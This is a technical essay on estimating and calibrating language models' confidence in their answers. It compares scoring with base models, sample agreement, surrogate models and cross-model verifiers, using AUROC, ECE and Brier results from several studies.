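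A format problem of this kind ruins calibration but can preserve the ranking. If the format divides every answer's probability by 100, 0.7 becomes 0.007 and 0.2 becomes 0.002, and the order stays the same. An AUROC near 0.5 must therefore come from a format penalty that varies between questions or from something else. Scoring the same Qwen3 answers after five short-answer examples would show how much of the failure comes from the prompt.

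The researchers don't state how they averaged the token probabilities in this experiment, but they probably used the geometric mean, as they did for the tuned models' own probabilities. With BaseCal's arithmetic mean, predictable later tokens would have kept the scores of multi-token answers well above zero.

Better formatting wouldn't be enough for mathematics problems. GSM8K problems usually take several steps of arithmetic, and a base model that has to give the answer immediately can't write out those steps first. A low probability may therefore only mean that the problem is hard to solve without written steps.

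*CALIBER* (2026) trains reasoning models to state their confidence before and after they reason, with a different target for each statement. The early statement should match the model's success rate on the question, and the later one should match whether this particular answer is correct. Swapping the targets made calibration worse, especially on unfamiliar data. A base score computed without the chain uses even less information than the early statement, since it reflects how well the base model can guess the answer without any working.

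### Copying the answer from the chain

When the base model's input includes the reasoning chain, the probability of the boxed tokens mostly measures whether the response is consistent with itself. The response has usually stated the result before the box, perhaps as "so the total is 42". The most likely content of the box is then 42, whether or not the arithmetic was right.

The tuned models' own probabilities show this effect. Zollo and colleagues measured the boxed tokens' probabilities in nine reasoning models on mathematics and six on factual questions. The ECE was 0.147 on mathematics, where accuracy averaged 84%, and 0.445 on factual questions, where it averaged 50%. Since the models were overconfident, their average confidence must have been about 0.99 on mathematics and 0.94 on factual questions. The AUROC over all the combinations was 0.622. *NeuroSym-Cal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues,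 2026) uses the term "confidence saturation" for what seems to be the same problem in code generation.

A base model would probably copy in the same way. One could check by replacing the final result with the same wrong number in the chain and in the box. If the base model's probability for the boxed number hardly changed, the score would be measuring copying.

### Wording, length and the few tokens that matter

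The response score averages over every token in the response. On the factual questions, the Qwen3 models' average response lengths ranged from 534 to 1,741 tokens. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and a geometric mean token probability of 0.5. If one decisive digit has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9, the score falls to 0.498. If 100 tokens of phrasing have a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, it falls to 0.489. Slightly unusual phrasing therefore lowers the score about five times as much as an error to which the base model assigns a very low probability.

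Dilution can explain a ranking that is no better than chance, but not one that puts wrong answers above right ones. Differences in response length might explain that. Wrong responses to reasoning problems tend to be longer, and long responses often repeat themselves, which makes their later tokens easy to predict. The opening also has less effect on the score of a long response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found that reinforcement learning changes next-token probabilities most near the start of a response. If the base model gives the first 50 tokens a probability of 0.2 each and the rest 0.6, a 500-token response scores 0.54 and a 2,000-token response scores 0.58, so right answers get lower scores if they come from shorter responses.

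This explanation is easy to test by computing the AUROC separately within groups of responses of similar length. If the backwards ranking disappears within each group, length was the cause.

### Does the base model find the reasoning strange?

Zollo and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning from a much more capable model may differ so much from the base model's own text that the base model's probabilities no longer reflect correctness. Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suggests that the two kinds of text may not be so different.

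Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the *perplexity* of responses, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For each of two problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, they generated 16 responses with Qwen2.5 7B and 16 with a version trained by RLVR. The base model assigned the RLVR version's responses perplexities similar to those of its own more probable responses. The sample is small, but the result fits the paper's broader finding that base models, given enough attempts, solve nearly all the problems that their RLVR versions solve.

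*Sparse but Critical* compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5 32B and its RLVR versions at every position in responses written by the RLVR versions. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Numerals and operators dominated the unchanged positions. So if an RLVR model makes an arithmetic error, the base model will usually give the wrong digit about the same probability as the tuned model does, and the base model's score adds little information.

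The few positions that did change had a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the RLVR model's choices as it wrote, its accuracy rose towards the RLVR model's. Replacing a similarly small number of the RLVR model's tokens with the base model's choices brought accuracy down to the base model's level. A base score penalises the tuned model at exactly these positions, because the base model would have chosen a different token there. Good token choices may therefore lower an answer's score, which is another possible reason for a backwards ranking.

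The base model's confidence could be low on problems that training has fixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, but only 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. Even a score that perfectly reflected the base model's ability would give these correct answers a confidence of about 0.24. The problems were selected because the base model had failed on them, so the gap would be smaller on a random sample.

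These results may not carry over to Qwen3. *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at far more positions than RLVR did. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, can teach it to solve problems that its base cannot. If the smaller Qwen3 models learned to reason by imitating a larger one, their base models could assign much lower probabilities to their chains than to an RLVR model's. Comparing the base model's perplexity on its own correct solutions with its perplexity on the tuned model's would show whether this happens.

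### Many phrasings of one answer

In free text, the base model's probability for an answer also depends on how many other ways there are to say it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021), named after this effect, gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle", another option, even if the model gives most of its probability to baths of some kind.

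Their correction divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:". The ratio measures how much more likely the question makes the answer, so rare phrasings are no longer at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another science test.

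Surface form competition is a bigger problem for measuring confidence than for choosing an option. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of unlisted strings is less than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and unlisted strings have the remaining 0.3. If 0.25 of that is other wordings of the top option, the choice is unaffected, but the model's confidence in it should be 0.75 instead of 0.5.

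Averaging over a response's tokens doesn't include the probability of its alternative wordings. Where several words would do equally well, the base model gives the one that was written only a share of the probability.

### Why agreement among samples works better

The probability that a model reaches an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that it might write:

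$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid r, x).$$

Sample agreement estimates this sum directly. Each new response draws a chain at random, and the user counts how many responses end in the same answer, however their chains are worded. The response score uses only one term of the sum, in which the probability of the chain's wording far outweighs that of the answer. *PiCSAR* (2025) uses the same two factors to choose between several solutions to one problem, adding the log probability of the chain to that of the answer given the chain. This is easier than comparing answers to different questions, because the problem is the same for every candidate.

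*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and found that methods based on agreement among a model's sampled answers had lower calibration error than existing ways of correcting its confidence after training.

Sample agreement takes more computation than base scoring, since it needed 100 more responses, while base scoring needs only one pass of a second model over existing text. A fairer comparison is with the tuned model's own token probability, which takes no extra computation. Across all 36 combinations of model and dataset in the main experiments, the geometric mean of this probability over the response had an AUROC of 0.655. This figure includes other model families, but it is well above the base models' best result on Qwen3.

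Most of the paper is about estimating sample agreement with fewer responses. The method, BASC, has the tuned model answer each of 400 questions twice and records whether the two answers agree. One pair is too little evidence to judge a single question, but among questions with similar token probabilities, the share of agreeing pairs estimates how often the model repeats itself. BASC uses that share as the new confidence, so each new question needs only one response. This reduced the tuned models' ordinary ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 without labels or a base model, but left the ranking about as weak as before, with an AUROC of 0.647. Training a small classifier on the model's hidden states, with five responses per question, raised the AUROC to 0.708, far below the 0.836 that 100 samples achieve.

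Sample agreement still misses self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. This probably explains the method's poor calibration on WebQuestions. An outside check would be most valuable for these errors.

### Why BaseCal can still work on short answers

TriviaQA and WebQuestions appear in both studies, but almost everything else differs.

| | BaseCal | Qwen3 experiment |
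|---|---|---|
| Tuned models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B |
| Prompt | Asks for a brief answer, five examples | Asks for step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
| Text scored | Short answer | Answer without its chain, or whole response |
| Averaging | Arithmetic mean | Not stated, probably geometric mean |
| Marking | Another language model | String matching |
| Brier score, TriviaQA | 0.172 to 0.195 | 0.469 (answer), 0.263 (response) |
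| Brier score, WebQuestions | 0.248 to 0.280 | 0.352 (answer), 0.240 (response) |

On WebQuestions, the response score had a slightly better Brier score than BaseCal, but both were close to 0.25, which is what always predicting 0.5 would get. The main contrast is on TriviaQA, where the base score worked well for short answers.

BaseCal has no published AUROC, but we can infer something about its ranking from its Brier scores. If a score carries no information about which answers are right, its Brier score is at least $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.341 on TriviaQA because it was overconfident, so its accuracy can't have been above 66%. At any accuracy between 34% and 66%, an uninformative score would have a Brier score of at least 0.22, but the base score's was 0.179. So the base score helped separate right answers from wrong ones, unless the model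 was right less than a quarter of the time.

Both results make sense if base scoring requires that the base model can produce the answer without working it out and that the prompt makes a short answer the natural continuation. BaseCal's factual questions met both conditions. The mathematics problems given to the Qwen3 models usually did not meet the first, and seem never to have met the second.

### Remedies for long answers

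The simplest remedy is to score only the answer. The Qwen3 experiment includes a version of this, and it failed, though apparently with an unsuitable prompt. Keeping the chain in the context while scoring the answer would fix the prompt, but the base model could then predict the answer by copying it from the chain.

A better version would restate the answer in a fixed short form. The user would take "Canberra" out of the tuned model's response, place it after the question in BaseCal's five-example prompt, and score it with the base model. This removes the reasoning chain, the style and most of the variation in length. Neither study tests this method on a reasoning model. It should help with factual questions, where the base model can often recall the answer without much reasoning, but it should fail on mathematics because the base model wouldn't see the working.

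Grouping equivalent answers deals with surface form competition. The user samples short answers from the base model and counts how many mean the same as the tuned model's answer. This should work better for short factual answers than for mathematics, given Nakkiran and colleagues' results on semantic calibration. Grouping may matter less once answers are short. When Zollo and colleagues replaced matching by meaning with matching by exact wording in BASC, calibration on the factual questions hardly changed. Holtzman and colleagues' correction takes less computation because it needs no sampling, but it produces a ratio that someone would still have to convert into a confidence. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.3 after the question and 0.001 after the generic prompt gets a value of 300.

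A response of several paragraphs has no single final answer to extract, so it would have to be split into claims. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would become the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", and the base model would score the answer "Warsaw". Neither study tries this. Scoring each claim separately would show the user which ones to check. A single score for the whole text would be hard to interpret even if it were calibrated. If a text makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%.

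## What if the matching base model is not available?

All the base-scoring experiments described so far used the tuned model's own base. Outsiders often can't get that base model, and sometimes they have very little access to the tuned model either. The methods differ in how much access they need.

| Method | Needed from the tuned model | Needed from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| BaseCal-ReEval | Text of the answer | Full weights |
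| BaseCal-Proj | Final hidden states | Full weights during training, then only the output layer |
| DACA | Option probabilities | Option probabilities on a set of unmarked questions |
| SupportCal | Option probabilities | The same as DACA, plus option probabilities from other base models |
| Mixing logits | Probabilities for every option or token | The same, for every answer |
| Sample agreement | Text of many answers | Nothing |

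DACA's formula uses the tuned model's logits, but the logarithms of its probabilities work just as well, because they differ from the logits only by a constant. However, if a service reports only the most probable tokens, an unlikely option may be missing from its list.

Tan and colleagues list closed models as a limitation of BaseCal, but BaseCal-ReEval can still work if only the tuned model is closed. When a company tunes a public base model and sells access to the tuned version, a customer can score its answers with the public base model. The customer has to know which base model the company used. If the company adds hidden instructions to every prompt, the two models won't receive the same input.

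### Which base models are public?

Luo, Lin and colleagues had a matching base checkpoint for every tuned model they tested. Those models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5 families. Availability can vary within a family. For example, Qwen3 has a public base model at 14B but not at 32B.

Closed services generally keep their base models private. Luo and colleagues give GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as examples of models without an accessible base. DeepSeek has in fact published V3's base weights, but at 671 billion parameters the model is too large for most users to run.

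A checkpoint labelled "base" may also have been trained on data similar to post-training data, as Olmo 3's was during midtraining. If such data already made the base model overconfident, comparing it with its tuned version would understate how much instruction data harms calibration, and the base would be a worse reference than an earlier checkpoint. This could happen even though midtraining uses log loss, since Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning with the same loss harmed calibration.

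Instruction data might also make a base model more useful for scoring. A base model that has seen many questions followed by direct answers should assign such answers higher probability, which would reduce the format problems that may have spoiled the Qwen3 experiment. Scoring the same answers with Olmo 3's checkpoints from before and after midtraining would test this.

### Borrowing a base from another family

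Luo and colleagues used three small base models to set the temperatures of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Reference base model | Reference's own ECE | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | – | 21.23% | 20.47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.45% | 7.98% | 7.13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.99% | 7.82% | 6.99% |
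| Gemma 3 12B | 4.42% | 6.99% | 6.72% |

(DeepSeek-V3's result with Qwen2.5 7B is identical to that base's own ECE, including the margin of error, so it may be a copying mistake.)

Each reference removed roughly two thirds of the error. Better-calibrated references gave slightly better results, but when the references' own ECEs differed by 5 points, the results differed by only 1 point for GPT-4o and less for DeepSeek-V3. The choice of reference probably matters so little because the reference is used only to set one temperature.

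With their own bases as references, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reached 3.46% and 3.94% on the same dataset. The tuned models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but there is reason to expect a weak reference to do worse. Suppose GPT-4o and a small base give the same answer to 60 of 100 questions, and 51 of those answers are correct. The base's average confidence on these questions might be only 0.70, because it is weaker at medicine, and DACA would then lower GPT-4o's confidence to about 0.70. If GPT-4o is also right on 25 of the other 40 questions, its overall accuracy is 76%, so it ends up underconfident.

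A base model of a different size from the same family is another possible substitute. On TruthfulQA, Luo and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 32B base model for every size of Qwen2.5. The ECE fell from 29.9% to 6.2% for the 7B model, but only from 47.2% to 25.4% for the 14B model and from 46.2% to 17.5% for the 72B model. They didn't repeat the test with each model's own base, so it's unclear whether the size mismatch explains the larger errors.

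### A surrogate's confidence in its own answer

In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) studied closed models when GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 gave users no token probabilities. For each multiple-choice question, they took the closed model's answer and assigned it the confidence that a *surrogate* model, Llama 2 70B, had in its *own* answer. They compared this with asking the closed model to state its confidence, using up to 250 questions from each of 12 datasets. The table shows the average AUROC.

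| Answering model | Stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence | Best weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The surrogate, Llama 2, helped GPT-3.5 a lot and GPT-4 hardly at all. Combining Llama 2's probability with GPT-4's stated confidence helped GPT-4 more than the surrogate alone did, mainly because Llama 2 broke ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, and giving Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1% raised the AUROC to 0.692. On TruthfulQA, the surrogate alone was worse than GPT-4's stated confidence, with an AUROC of about 0.54 against 0.665.

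The base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B did about equally well as surrogates. Even if the base version was better calibrated, it wasn't noticeably better at ranking GPT-4's answers.

This kind of score can only measure how hard a question is, because it doesn't depend on the closed model's answer. Suppose GPT-4 gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, while Llama 2 gives Canberra a probability of 0.95. GPT-4's wrong answer then gets a confidence of 0.95. Using Llama 2's probability for Sydney instead would give it a confidence of at most 0.05.

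The two kinds of score also need different surrogates. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a surrogate worked better when it got the same questions right as the closed model. Llama 2 70B's correctness had a correlation of 0.39 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.19 for the weaker 13B version. But when the surrogate scores the answer itself, shared mistakes are harmful, as they are with a matching base model.

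### Scoring the answer with an unrelated model

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model, the *verifier*, read the question and the first model's answer, and they computed two scores. *Cross-model perplexity* is the answer's perplexity under the verifier, so ranking answers by it is the same as base scoring with the geometric mean, but with the verifier in place of the base model. *Cross-model entropy* measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability across possible tokens at each position, regardless of which token the first model wrote there.

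The seven tuned models had 0.27 to 8 billion parameters, and the verifier was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. When the verifier is much more accurate, a user could take its answers instead, so the pairs of unrelated models with 7 to 8 billion parameters are the most relevant here. The table gives the average AUROC of the six such pairs on each dataset.

| Questions | Answering model's own entropy | Verifier's perplexity | Verifier's entropy |
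|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA, without passages | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with passages | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The verifier's perplexity had a clear advantage only on MMLU, and that advantage came from the two pairs in which OLMo 3 7B wrote the answers. OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing on MMLU (0.503). In the other four pairs, the answering model's own entropy averaged 0.70 and the verifier's perplexity averaged 0.69. On TriviaQA without passages, where BaseCal did best on free text, an unrelated verifier's perplexity ranked answers worse than the answering model's own entropy did.

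Having the verifier answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers match often works better than using its perplexity. Across the pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points, checking for a match had an AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K, compared with 0.623 for perplexity. It takes more computation, since the verifier has to write out its own solution. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, the two methods were almost equal (0.756 and 0.749), so the exact probability gave no clear advantage over knowing whether the models agreed.

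Gorbett and Jana cite a related result by Hamidieh and colleagues, also from 2026. Differences in meaning between answers from several models of similar size revealed uncertainty that repeated samples from one model had missed.

### Different tokens, different scores

An unrelated model usually splits text into different tokens, which changes any average of token probabilities. Suppose the answer is "1942". One model treats it as a single token with a probability of 0.30. Another writes it digit by digit, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.35. Their product is also about 0.30, so both models give the year about the same probability, but the second model's arithmetic mean is 0.80 and its geometric mean is 0.74. DACA avoids this problem on multiple-choice questions because both models assign probabilities to the same option letters. BaseCal-Proj would be hard to adapt to an unrelated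 model because its training matches the two models' hidden states token by token.

Tokenisation may also have distorted some of Gorbett and Jana's results. For Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA with passages, the model's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847, but its own perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.301. The two should be similar, because each model always wrote its most probable token, and for such tokens low entropy guarantees low perplexity. The two measures agree closely for Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA, but not for Mistral or OLMo. One possible cause is that the software split the answers into tokens differently when it scored them than when the models wrote them.

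Such a fault could have affected the verifiers' scores too. When Qwen2.5 7B checked the same Mistral answers, its perplexity ranked them backwards, with an AUROC of 0.42. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the two models being almost equally accurate and having similar gaps in their knowledge. A scoring fault seems at least as likely, because Mistral's own perplexity also failed on these answers.

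Gorbett and Jana also acknowledge that, as in base scoring, unexpected phrasing can worsen a right answer's score.

### Is a related model a better judge?

An unrelated model was trained on different data, so it should share fewer of the tuned model's factual errors. But it may also lack facts the tuned model learned, and it will then give low probabilities to right answers.

Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU, diversity between models matters more than the verifier's ability. The correlation between the verifier's lead in accuracy and its AUROC was only 0.12 there, compared with 0.63 on TriviaQA. Some of their other results are evidence against this view. For each of two small models, they compared two larger verifiers of similar size, one from the same family and one unrelated. The table gives the AUROC of the verifier's perplexity, with the verifier's own accuracy in brackets.

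| Questions | Answering model | Verifier from the same family | Unrelated verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.841 (72%) | 0.749 (62%) |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.817 (62%) | 0.786 (72%) |
| TriviaQA, without passages | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.793 (59%) | 0.776 (67%) |
| TriviaQA, without passages | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.938 (67%) | 0.738 (59%) |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.664 (90%) | 0.644 (61%) |
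| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.653 (61%) | 0.652 (90%) |

The related verifier did at least as well in every row, including the three where it was the less accurate of the two. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Related models may have an advantage because they split text in similar ways and tend to phrase answers alike, so a low probability more often reflects the answer's content.

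These verifiers were larger tuned models, not the answering model's own base. None of the studies described here scores the same answers with both the matching base and an equally able unrelated model, so they don't show that the matching base is the better judge. On GSM8K, unrelated models even did better in the available results. When Zollo and colleagues used Qwen3 bases to score their tuned versions' full responses, wrong responses tended to rank above correct ones, with an average AUROC of 0.385. Gorbett and Jana's unrelated verifiers, which were similar in size to the answering model, averaged 0.68. But those verifiers were tuned models and read solutions of at most 256 tokens, so the difference may have nothing to do with whether the two models were related.
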